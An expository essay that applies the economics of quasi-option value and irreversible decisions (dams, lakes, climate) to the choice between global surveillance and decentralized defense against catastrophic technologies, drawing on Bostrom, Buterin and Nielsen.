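# Quasi-option value and the choice between global surveillance and decentralized defense

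## The choice: global surveillance, decentralized defense or waiting

Quasi-option value is an economics term for the gain from being able to use later information because one has not yet taken an irreversible step. A step is irreversible if it removes later options or makes them much more expensive or less likely to succeed. The idea applies to the question of how the world should protect itself if technology gives small groups, or even single people, the means to kill millions. One proposal is worldwide surveillance, with an authority that can stop an attack before it happens. Another is to spread protective technology, such as vaccines and air filters, among many independent people and institutions. Someone unsure which would work might prefer to wait and learn more, since a surveillance system may be hard to dismantle. But dangerous knowledge may be impossible to take back once it spreads,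 so waiting is not obviously the cautious choice.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares human invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (partly harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to careful policy.

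Bostrom's main example is a counterfactual he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could hardly have kept the secret, because persuading other physicists to stop publishing would have meant telling them why. A government ban on nuclear physics would have left many dismissed physicists guessing at the reason, and some would have guessed right. Many cities would have been destroyed before governments could confiscate all the glass and batteries. In the version Bostrom labels optimistic, the survivors live with paid informants, police raids on their homes and continuous digital monitoring.

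The hypothesis generalizes from this. If technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition is roughly the present world order, and it has three features:

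- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a serious crime.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where states see vital security interests at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few actors (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

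Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. Some involve states with strong reasons to strike first, or many people who each do a little damage. Easy nukes belong to Type-1, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A more destructive technology can qualify even if it is harder to use. Bostrom thinks it plausible that the residual includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If 8,000 people each tried once to destroy a city and defenses stopped 99.9% of them, eight cities would still be lost.

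Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it does not.

### Two ways to protect a vulnerable world

Bostrom considers milder remedies and finds that none works in general. Secrecy fails once other people rediscover the idea. Controls on materials fail when the materials are widely available, and the threat of punishment does not deter people who accept their own ruin. He thinks centralized security could stabilize most vulnerabilities. It would prevent catastrophe through worldwide surveillance and an authority able to stop dangerous acts before they happen.

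He illustrates global surveillance with a scenario he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and audio, and software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer over an audio link or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own.

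Such a system may soon be affordable. Bostrom calculates that if the cost falls to around $140 per person per year, continuously monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year. Bostrom assumes the $140 figure and does not estimate what the tags would cost now, but he adds that at that price the system would plausibly pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime.

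The other half is global governance. A single release of an engineered pathogen could kill billions, so one country that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps to protect their privacy, would leave everyone else exposed. Some institution would have to make every state take part in the monitoring. Bostrom grants that surveillance and global governance could protect despots from rebellion, and he doesn't say whether preventing a catastrophe would be worth that risk.

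Decentralized defense means preventing or surviving catastrophe through protective technology and institutions held by many independent actors. Its best-known advocate is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues for technologies that favor defense without giving central authorities more power. The "d" stands for several words, including "defensive", "decentralized" and "democratic", and "acc" is short for "acceleration". Buterin rejects the freedom tag because central authorities are often the source of the danger themselves, and he notes that government-funded virus research may have started the Covid-19 pandemic.

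Buterin describes how a new virus might fare in 2042. In his scenario, wastewater monitoring and open analysis of social media caught the previous two potential pandemics early. A day after scientists sequence the new virus, a software update lets pocket air testers detect it. Instructions for a vaccine that any modern medical facility can make should follow within weeks. Meanwhile, most people rely on filtered and ventilated air. About 60% of them wear a mask when a tester beeps and stay home when they test positive, which is enough that each case causes fewer than one further infection on average and the outbreak dies away. The scenario illustrates the defense that advocates have in mind, which has many cheap layers, none of which has to be perfect, and needs no authority that sees everything. It does not show that such a defense is feasible. For computers, the counterparts are sandboxing,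 which confines a faulty program so that it cannot damage the rest of the machine, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets its specification.

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, compares the task to fire safety. Societies limit fires by changing the surroundings, rather than by trying to make matches that can't burn down houses. They use better materials, building codes, alarms and fire brigades, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. Similar changes to buildings could protect people against pathogens. Nielsen repeats a half-serious observation that laboratory space built for dangerous microbes costs only a small multiple of San Francisco real estate, which suggests that a frightened enough society could afford to protect much of its indoor space. The idea also has backers in business. 80,000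 Hours, a careers organization that interviewed Buterin, reported that the startup incubator Entrepreneur First, which Matt Clifford co-founded, had launched a program for companies building defensive technology.

Some advocates of decentralized defense accept some surveillance. Nielsen observes that it plays an important role in fire, aviation and nuclear safety, and he hopes for systems whose limits are enforced by cryptography or physical law, so that nobody has to trust the people in charge. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* proposes "multipolar active shields", networks of sensors and automated responses whose parts also monitor one another and act together against any part that goes rogue. It also says that detecting the misuse of biotechnology or nanotechnology this way might take almost unimaginable levels of monitoring. The disagreement with Bostrom is therefore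 partly about how much surveillance there should be and partly about whether any one body should control it.

### The offense-defense balance

Which proposal is right depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning how much it costs to cause great harm compared with preventing it. The term comes from the study of war. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera uses it for the relative ease of aggression and defense against aggression, and he calls a period offense-dominant when conquest is merely easier than usual. For catastrophes, the world is offense-dominant if an attacker can do enormous damage for much less than it costs everyone else to prevent it, and defense-dominant in the opposite case.

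In a defense-dominant world, centralized security would create risks of oppression to provide protection that filters, vaccines and secure software could have provided anyway. But if the world stays offense-dominant, decentralized defense would eventually let through an attack that civilization could not withstand. Buterin comes close to conceding this second point when he writes that, where offense has the advantage, there is a constant risk either of catastrophe or of someone setting themselves up as protector and staying on top permanently.

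The long run matters more than the balance in any given year. In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability opens when someone discovers the dangerous technique and closes if protection later becomes affordable. If no protection is possible, the vulnerability is permanent. A permanent vulnerability might justify a permanent institution, while a temporary one calls for measures that last until protection is affordable.

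Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, use the balance between offense and defense to propose a rule for technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses. Defense-dominant technology should spread widely, and catastrophic offense-dominant technology should not. Favoring offense is not enough to justify restriction. Lock picks arguably favor the burglar, but they need no global regime to contain them because the harm they can do is limited. The rule is sensible, but applying it requires knowing which kind of technology is at hand, often before anyone has built it.

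Computer security has the most evidence, but that evidence is inconclusive. According to the first update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), one AI system in a US government competition found 77% of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. Attackers can use the same ability. They need only one serious flaw, so a defender who wants full security has to fix them all. But most attacks take several steps, and defenders can catch the intruder at any of them. In the following year's report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still found it uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

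The answer may also differ across and within domains. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that web browsers get frequent updates, while the software that runs power grids and water plants can go unpatched for years. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that poorly funded organizations with old systems face stronger attackers but cannot adopt the new defenses. In biology, Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage, because a pathogen copies itself while a cure takes time to develop. This unevenness is a serious problem for decentralized defense. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about the strategy because it would have to work in every domain that could produce a weapon of mass destruction.

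The historical record is somewhat reassuring, but less than it first appears. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* notes that computer viruses never grew to endanger a large part of the internet economy, and that war deaths per capita show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, through all the major technological revolutions. On this view, anyone who expects a sudden shift bears the burden of proof. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, objects that death rates do not necessarily measure the balance, since wars in which defense is strong can drag on and kill more people, as the First World War did. Also, only a civilization that has not drawn a black ball can compile such statistics, so a reassuring record is weak evidence about the balls still in the urn.

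Some of the uncertainty is about nature. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they knew enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, one of them could set the whole surface alight, because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example illustrates how a civilization could live in a vulnerable world without suspecting it.

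The balance also depends on what people do. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen argues that whether a discovery is ruinous depends on the surroundings it arrives in and on the order in which technologies appear. For example, the effect of a working missile shield depends on whether it comes before or after many countries have long-range missiles. He allows that some discoveries might defeat every possible defense. For the rest, people partly create the balance, and anyone who plans to wait until it becomes clear should take that into account.

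### Four courses of action

Someone who has to decide without knowing the balance has four broad options. The list is a synthesis. Bostrom, Buterin, and Hendrycks and colleagues each discuss some of these options under other names.

The first option is to centralize now, which means building worldwide surveillance and the authority to act on it before any particular threat appears. Bostrom considers this mainly because such a system would take years to build, while a threat might give only days of warning. The second option is to commit to decentralized defense, which means funding protective technology, spreading it widely and relying on it instead of a global authority.

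The third option is passive waiting, which means postponing the choice while dangerous technology continues to spread. It requires no decision from anyone. The fourth is an enforced pause, in which someone holds back that spread while the choice remains open. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt in AI development could last, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and no state could verify that its rivals had stopped. Buterin proposes building the enforcement into hardware. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received new signatures every week from three international bodies, and the signatures would work for every chip or for none. This is meant to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He considers it a stopgap, because a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do about five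 years earlier. An enforced pause also needs a small amount of central authority, in this case the three bodies that sign.

Passive waiting and decentralized defense are easy to confuse because neither involves a global authority and both let most technology develop freely, but only decentralized defense builds protection in the meantime. After a decade of work on defense, schools and offices have air filters, sewers have sensors, factories can switch to a new vaccine, and water plants run software that someone has checked. After a decade of passive waiting, the buildings and software are much as they were, and more people know how to attack them. Buterin similarly distinguishes his position from that of people who want to accelerate decentralized technology without caring whether it favors defense. He thinks they have no answer to a world that favors attackers.

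Building defenses does not stop dangerous technology from spreading either, so it could still fail if offense has a permanent advantage. But it can be combined with a pause, which Buterin wants mainly to allow more time for building defenses. Passive waiting also provides time, but people gain only what they happen to learn during it.

Each course leaves different options open for later. A society that centralizes may be unable to go back. One that waits may let the technology spread too far for surveillance to control it, even if centralizing is still nominally possible. Economists who study irreversible decisions have ways to value these differences, and can help work out which of the four courses keeps the most useful choices open.

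## What Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed

In economists' standard example, a government can dam a wild valley this year, or leave it alone and perhaps build later. Flooding the valley would be irreversible. The government has a fair idea of what the electricity is worth, but botanists have barely begun to study the valley's plants. An analyst would normally replace each unknown with its expected value (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability) and recommend building if the benefits exceed the costs. Two papers from 1974 showed that this method understates the case for waiting whenever the government could learn more in the meantime.

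According to Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, the immediate inspiration for Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, was a 1967 article by John Krutilla. Krutilla called for public protection of places of natural beauty because markets give nobody an incentive to provide them. Arrow and Fisher found a further reason to protect such places, which comes from uncertainty and irreversibility together. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who rely on expected values will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome.

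Both results depend on an asymmetry between the two choices. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, illustrate it with the geysers of Yellowstone National Park, which could supply steam for power stations. Congress has chosen to preserve them, but it could repeal the protection whenever the country needed the energy. If power companies had drawn off the superheated water instead, the underground pressure would eventually have dropped, Old Faithful would have stopped erupting, and no later law could have restarted it. Fisher and Krutilla see the same asymmetry where restoration is possible but would take too much money or time.

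### The model and the proof

In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) sets out the argument in a simple two-period form. In the first period, a planner either develops the valley or preserves it. The planner can choose again in the second period if the valley is still wild, but a developed valley stays developed. The planner knows the benefits for the first period, but those for the second depend on something still unknown, such as whether one of the valley's plants contains a useful drug. The planner can assign probabilities to the possible answers and learns the true one before the second period begins.

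Let b₀ be the first-period benefits of preserving the valley and b₁ those of developing it, after subtracting costs. For the second period, let W be the benefits if the valley stays wild, X the benefits if the planner develops it only then, and Y the benefits if the planner developed it at the start. All of these are in present values, and W, X and Y depend on the unknown fact. With E for expected value, the planner's prospects are as follows:

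- Developing now is worth D = b₁ + E[Y].
- Preserving the valley forever is worth N = b₀ + E[W].
- Preserving it now, with the freedom to develop later but no new information, is worth P = b₀ + max(E[W], E[X]).
- Preserving it now and learning the truth before choosing again is worth L = b₀ + E[max(W, X)].

P and L contain the same quantities and differ only in whether averaging or choosing comes first. A planner who learns nothing must average over all the possibilities and then pick one course for every case, while a planner who learns the truth picks the better course in each case before averaging the results.

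The proof starts with D, the value of developing now. A planner who develops now has nothing left to decide in the second period, so D is the same whether or not new information arrives.

That leaves L and P. Whatever the truth about the plants, the better of W and X is at least as large as W. Since this holds in every case, it also holds on average, so E[max(W, X)] is at least E[W]. By the same reasoning it is at least E[X], and so it is at least as large as the larger of the two:

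E[max(W, X)] ≥ max(E[W], E[X])

Therefore L ≥ P. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann 1989) derives the same inequality from Jensen's inequality, a general theorem about averages. The prospect of learning can raise the value of preserving the valley but has no effect on the value of developing it. So a planner who would preserve the valley without expecting to learn anything will still preserve it when expecting to learn, while one who would have developed it may wait. The irreversibility effect is this tendency of the prospect of learning to favor the choice that keeps more options open.

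Irreversibility enters the proof only where D stays the same. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, explain that Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, treats the case for flexibility as the gain from information if the planner has preserved the valley minus the gain if the planner has developed it. The gain after development is zero because the planner can no longer act on the news. If the planner could drain the reservoir and restore the original valley for free, information would be equally useful after either choice and the difference would be zero.

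The inequality is strict only if the planner might learn something that would change the decision. If either preserving or developing the valley were better in every possible case, a botanical survey would be worth nothing to the planner. If the planner gets only better estimates of W and X, the same proof works with those estimates in place of the true values, although the gain is usually smaller.

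Dasgupta's version of the model makes the size of the gain easier to see. Suppose that developing a forest now brings a known benefit this period, and that next period development will turn out either good or bad. Its expected value next period is high enough that a planner who learned nothing new would develop the forest then. A planner who waits gives up this period's benefit but learns the outcome before deciding, and so avoids the loss if the news is bad. Developing now is therefore right only if this period's benefit exceeds the probability of bad news times the resulting loss, discounted to the present. For example, with a 25% chance of losing $20 million and no discounting, developing now would have to bring in more than $5 million this period. If development were reversible, any positive amount would be enough. The planner doesn't have to be risk-averse, because the calculation uses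 only averages.

### When to act now

In this notation, quasi-option value is L − P, the value that learning adds if the planner has preserved the valley. Simple option value is P − N, the gain from being able to develop the valley later even if the planner learns nothing. Neither can be negative, and their sum is L − N, the advantage of keeping the decision open over ruling out development for good.

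The usual test in cost-benefit analysis is whether a project's net present value, D − N, is positive. This compares developing now with never developing at all. But a planner who can wait should compare D with L, and subtracting N from both gives Traeger's rule:

Act now only if net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value.

The simple option value is easy to forget. If a project would still be worth doing next year, turning it down today only delays it. A planner who ignored this and weighed net present value against quasi-option value alone would sometimes act too soon.

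Traeger works through a project that costs 1 and pays either 2 or 0, with even odds. The expected payoff is 1, so the net present value is 0. Waiting without learning is also worth 0, since the planner would face the same gamble a period later. But a planner who waits and learns will build only if the payoff will be 2, which yields a profit of 1 in half of cases and nothing otherwise. The quasi-option value is therefore β/2, where β is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit next period. With β = 0.9, waiting to learn is worth 0.45 and building now is worth 0, yet the conventional test rates building now and not building as equally good.

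The gain depends on how good the information is. If the planner gets only a forecast that is right three times out of four in either case, the expected payoff after a favorable forecast is 1.5 and the expected profit is 0.5. A favorable forecast comes half the time, so having the forecast is worth β/4, half as much as certainty.

Waiting becomes costly when the project is better. Traeger raises the good payoff from 2 to 4 and leaves the bad one at 0. Building now has an expected profit of 1, while taking the same gamble a period later is worth β, the simple option value. A planner who waits and learns makes a profit of 3 half the time, worth 3β/2 today. The quasi-option value is 3β/2 − β, or β/2 again, because learning still avoids a wasted outlay of 1 half the time. Waiting is better if 3β/2 exceeds 1, which requires β above 2/3. Delay costs 1 − β in postponed profit and saves β/2 in expected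 waste.

The threshold limits how long the planner should wait for an answer. At a discount rate of 3% a year, β falls to 2/3 after about 14 years, so the planner should wait for a study that will take ten years but build now if it will take twenty. The quasi-option value is still positive in the twenty-year case, but too small to justify the delay.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, dispute A. Myrick Freeman's conclusion that quasi-option value could be negative. They say he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, L − D, which is negative when developing now is the better choice. Arrow and Fisher had been clear that an irreversible action can be worth taking. In their view, irreversibility reduces the benefits, which a planner weighs against the costs in the usual way.

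Fisher and Hanemann interpret quasi-option value as a tax on development that corrects the decisions of an official who ignores the prospect of new information. If the official subtracts it from the benefits of development, the decision comes out right. They agree with Freeman, though, that it is not a separate benefit that someone could estimate on its own and add to the total, as one might add the value of tourism. Anyone who can calculate it has already worked out the best decision both with and without learning.

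### The perennial corn

Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper applies the model to a real plant, with partly hypothetical numbers. In the 1970s, a search in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, found a wild relative of corn that grows back every year. If breeders could transfer this trait to ordinary corn, farmers would no longer have to prepare the ground and sow it each season. Fisher and Krutilla estimated that this could save American farmers around $4 billion a year, based on costs of $150 per hectare across 28 million hectares. The plant was growing in an area slated for development.

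In the illustration, preserving the land has a 25% chance of leading to a useful new corn, which could be worth up to $6.82 billion a year. Developing the land has a 90% chance of bringing a positive benefit, worth up to $7 billion. Fisher and Hanemann chose the $7 billion figure to be of the same order as the $6.82 billion, so it doesn't describe any actual project in Jalisco. The expected future benefits are $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation, so anyone who had to choose based on those figures would develop the land.

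Although the averages favor development by four to one, the option value (Fisher and Hanemann's name for quasi-option value) is $0.328 billion. The planner should develop the land now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that. This value comes from the less likely cases, in which the corn turns out to be valuable or development turns out badly. On Fisher and Hanemann's assumptions, the informed planner would preserve the land about one time in five.

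In the example, most of the case against developing now comes from the planner's ability to develop later. If the choice were now or never, development would have an expected future advantage of $2.348 billion, so it would be worth going ahead even at an immediate loss of almost that much. If the planner can develop the land later, that advantage is available without acting now, so immediate development has to at least break even in the first period. The prospect of learning raises that requirement to a surplus of $0.328 billion. In Traeger's terms, the simple option value is $2.348 billion, about seven times the quasi-option value of $0.328 billion.

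Fisher and Hanemann admit that the example is slightly unfair, because researchers had already found the plant. Estimates from actual decisions are rare. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Erwin Bulte and colleagues. They found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but that it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests are worth to the rest of the world. The theorem establishes only the direction of the effect, so its size has to be estimated case by case.

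### Measures with similar names

Economists use "option value" for several quantities. The best known outside environmental economics comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They compare a chance to invest with a call option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Their option value is the value of being able to invest now or later, with learning, minus the value of having to invest now or never. In the notation used for the valley, it is max(D, L) − max(D, N).

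Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the Dixit-Pindyck option value is the same as quasi-option value. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found a flaw in his proof and showed that the Dixit-Pindyck value also includes an effect of postponement unrelated to information. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt then worked out when the two are equal, for example when a planner who expected no new information would also wait and would gain nothing from investing later. If that planner would have invested at once, the Dixit-Pindyck value is smaller than quasi-option value, because part of the gain from waiting only offsets the postponed profit.

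Another related quantity is the ordinary value of information, max(D, L) − max(D, P), which is how much better the planner expects to do with the information than without it. Fisher and Hanemann point out that quasi-option value is the value of information conditional on the planner having preserved the valley. It is therefore always at least as large as the ordinary value of information. A planner who will build now in any case would pay nothing for a botanical survey, but the quasi-option value may still be positive.

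The table gives all of these measures for Traeger's examples and adds a case in which the project costs 2 now but only 1 next period, perhaps because engineers expect a cheaper design. In that case, the ordinary value of information differs from the Dixit-Pindyck value because a planner would wait for the lower price even without expecting to learn anything.

| Project | Discount factor | Net present value | Quasi-option value | Simple option value | Ordinary value of information | Dixit-Pindyck value | Better choice |
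|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1, pays 2 or 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Wait |
| Costs 1, pays 4 or 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Wait |
| Costs 1, pays 4 or 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Act now |
| Costs 2 now or 1 later, pays 4 or 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.35 | Wait |

The Dixit-Pindyck value is the more convenient guide to action. If it is positive, the planner should wait, and if it is zero, the ordinary net present value test gives the right answer. Quasi-option value does not work this way, as the project with a discount factor of 0.5 shows. But together with simple option value, it separates the gain from learning from the gain from merely being able to act later. This distinction is useful for the choice between global surveillance and decentralized defense, because a planner who waits might learn a great deal but lose the ability to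 centralize.

Even reference works use the names inconsistently. The OECD chapter defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative, either developing now or preserving forever. When waiting is the best choice, this is the same as Dixit and Pindyck's measure.

An older idea, also called option value, concerns risk aversion. Someone who isn't sure whether they will ever visit a national park might pay to guarantee that it stays open, much as people pay for insurance. Option value in this sense is the most they would pay for the guarantee minus the benefit they expect from the park. It involves no learning and no sequence of decisions, and economists now generally agree that it can be positive or negative. Arrow and Fisher called their own concept "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from this one.

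### What the result assumes

In the choice described earlier, setting up global surveillance corresponds to building the dam, and holding off corresponds to leaving the valley wild. None of these economists had surveillance in mind, and whether the result carries over depends on four features of the valley case that the security case may not share.

In Arrow, Fisher and Henry's analysis, only development is irreversible. If the planner delays building the dam, the valley stays as it was and the dam is just as easy to build a year later. Dangerous technology, however, may spread during a delay, in which case the prospect of learning may favor acting early.

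In the model, the planner learns equally well whatever happens to the valley in the first period. This assumption is reasonable for a botanical question, which researchers can answer without flooding anything, but less so for an offshore oil field, where people have to drill to find out what is there. What people can learn about surveillance or defensive technology may likewise depend on which one they try.

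The calculation of L, the value of waiting, assumes that one decision-maker acts throughout. Whoever chooses in the second period must see the new information, want the same things as the first-period planner, and be able to carry out the better option. If the valley passes to someone who will build regardless of what the botanists find, the quasi-option value disappears. If a future government has different aims, or several governments have to agree, L may greatly overstate what waiting is worth.

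Finally, the planner must either develop the whole valley or leave it alone. Arrow and Fisher allowed for developing part of it, but they assumed that benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, which makes one of the two extremes the best choice. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, confirm that the 1974 result holds in both settings and argue that it usually holds for intermediate choices too, though other economists had found that it often fails there. Surveillance can range from a register of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens to a camera around every neck, and a government could adopt some now and the rest later.

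## When doing nothing is the irreversible choice

Waiting keeps the dam planner's options open only because an undeveloped valley stays as it is. Many problems get worse if left alone. If a town puts off treating its sewage for a few years, its lake may no longer be able to recover. Starting treatment now leaves more options open, so Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result favors it.

Fisher and Hanemann (1986) studied this reversed case in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*. The town can stop treating its sewage if it learns that the lake was never in danger, or that future residents care little about it. But if the town pollutes the lake past recovery and then learns that the lake was valuable, it can't restore it.

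### The critical period

The lake example depends on hysteresis, which means that a damaged system may respond late when the cause of the damage stops, and may not recover along the same path by which it declined. Sewage carries nutrients into a lake, where they feed algae. After the town diverts its sewage, the nutrient level in the water eventually falls, but the lake holds more algae than it did at the same nutrient level when that level was rising. By then, much of the nutrient is in the algae, which sink to the bottom and recycle it.

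Lake trout recover more slowly, and sometimes not at all. While they are scarce, a less desirable species may take their niche and keep them from returning, even if the water becomes almost as clean as before. If the town had stopped polluting earlier, the trout might have come back, though perhaps only after many years and in smaller numbers. The state of the water therefore does not show whether the trout can still return. Fisher and Hanemann suggest studying changes lower in the food chain, such as the growth of algae, as an early sign of what will happen to the fish.

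They call a period critical if a planner who fails to act in it expects never to find action worthwhile afterwards, whatever new information arrives. The definition depends on what is worth doing, which can differ from what is physically possible. The trout could die out without making the period critical, if the town cares little enough about them. A town that let a steel mill open on the shore could later turn it into a bowling alley, but the period was still critical if the conversion would never be worth the money. The definition also depends on what the planner can foresee, so a period can be critical even if a surprise later makes action worthwhile.

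### Which way learning pushes

To isolate the effect of learning, Fisher and Hanemann compare two planners. One allows for future information when valuing each choice. The other revises plans as news arrives but always assumes that no more is coming. Let V be the value of a choice as the first planner calculates it, and V* its value as the second does. The second planner's comparison of acting with waiting then needs this correction:

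[V(act) − V*(act)] − [V(wait) − V*(wait)]

The first bracket is the value of later information if the planner acts now, and the second is its value if the planner does not. The prospect of learning strengthens the case for acting now if the difference is positive and weakens it if the difference is negative. In a critical period, waiting makes later information worthless, as building the dam did, so the second bracket is zero and the prospect of learning strengthens the case for acting now.

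Neither bracket can be negative, but in general their difference can have either sign. Suppose the lake can withstand one more period of untreated sewage but not two. If the town doesn't treat its sewage in the first period, the second is its last chance to protect the lake, and learning favors treatment then. In the first period, learning could favor either choice, because a town that delays treatment by one period can still use what it learns to decide whether to treat in the second.

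Slow recovery also has an uncertain effect. If leaving the lake untreated for one period does damage that lasts only through the next, the town may still have a useful decision to make in the meantime, so learning could favor either treating early or waiting. Fisher and Hanemann show that it favors early treatment only by assuming that acting is never worthwhile while the damage lasts and that the lake then starts completely fresh. They expect information to be worth more after acting in most real cases, but they leave the question to case studies.

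An invented example shows how the sign can change. Treating its sewage costs a town $3 million a year, and the town must treat it both this year and next to keep its trout. The trout are equally likely to be worth $10 million or nothing. If the town will never find out which, treating in both years loses $1 million on average, because it costs $6 million and the trout have an expected value of $5 million. If the town will find out before next year's decision, it can stop treatment if the trout turn out to be worthless. It then spends $3 million this year for an even chance of a net gain of $7 million next year, which is an average profit of $0.5 million. Once the town has started treatment, the option to treat again next year is worth $2 million on average without the information and $3.5 million with it, so the information is worth $1.5 million.

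Its value to a town that has waited depends on the cost of saving the trout after an untreated year. All figures are in millions of dollars, undiscounted.

| Cost of saving the trout next year | Value of information after treating now | Value of information after waiting | Correction term | Learning favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | Neither |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1 | Waiting |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | Neither |
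| 8 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Treating now |
| 10 or more | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Treating now |

If a rescue costs $10 million or more, no news could justify it, and this year's decision is critical. But at moderate costs the effect reverses. When a rescue costs $5 million, the town doesn't know whether to attempt it, so information is more useful than it would be to a town that can continue treatment for $3 million. A town that waits is still worse off because of the higher cost, but information makes up for part of the loss. A choice that only makes later options more expensive may therefore not produce the irreversibility effect.

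The sign of the correction term does not determine which option is better. When a rescue costs $8 million, the correction for learning favors treatment, but waiting is still better because its average gain is $1 million, compared with $0.5 million for treatment.

Often nobody knows when the critical period is. Fisher and Hanemann raise this question but give no separate result for it, and their definition requires the planner to know the period with certainty. In the example, suppose instead that the trout have a probability q of dying out after one untreated year, that the town can see whether they have died out, and that keeping any survivors costs the usual $3 million. Information is then worth 1.5 × (1 − q) to a town that waits, and the correction term is 1.5 × q. The value of learning counts in favor of treatment whenever q is above zero, but treatment is the better choice overall only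 if q exceeds about 86%, because waiting saves a year of costs.

*Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* (Mäler 2002) gives a more general result for a planner who can develop any amount of land but does not know whether the development will be permanent. The best amount to develop falls as the probability of permanence rises, and lies between the best amounts for certainly reversible and certainly permanent development. This holds even if the planner expects to learn nothing.

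### Climate policy, where both choices bind

The town could stop paying for treatment whenever it liked. Climate policy is harder because greenhouse gases accumulate and much of the spending on cutting them is also sunk, meaning it can't be recovered. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes how a government might want to emit less today to avoid irreversible damage, but might also want to invest less in pollution control to avoid buying equipment that turns out to be useless.

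Pindyck (1998) reports in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that Kolstad found faster learning reduces the best level of early emissions if control costs are not sunk, as the 1974 papers would suggest. If the costs are even partly sunk, the effect can go either way. The important constraint in Kolstad's model, as Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) explain in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, is that society can't reduce its emission controls in the second period, even if it learns that the damage will be small.

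*Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility* (Fisher and Narain, 2003) includes both constraints in a two-period model. Sunk equipment lowers the best initial investment in cutting emissions. Gases that do not decay raise it, as does a risk of damage that grows with the stock of gases. In the numerical results, sunk equipment had a much stronger effect than either of the other two factors.

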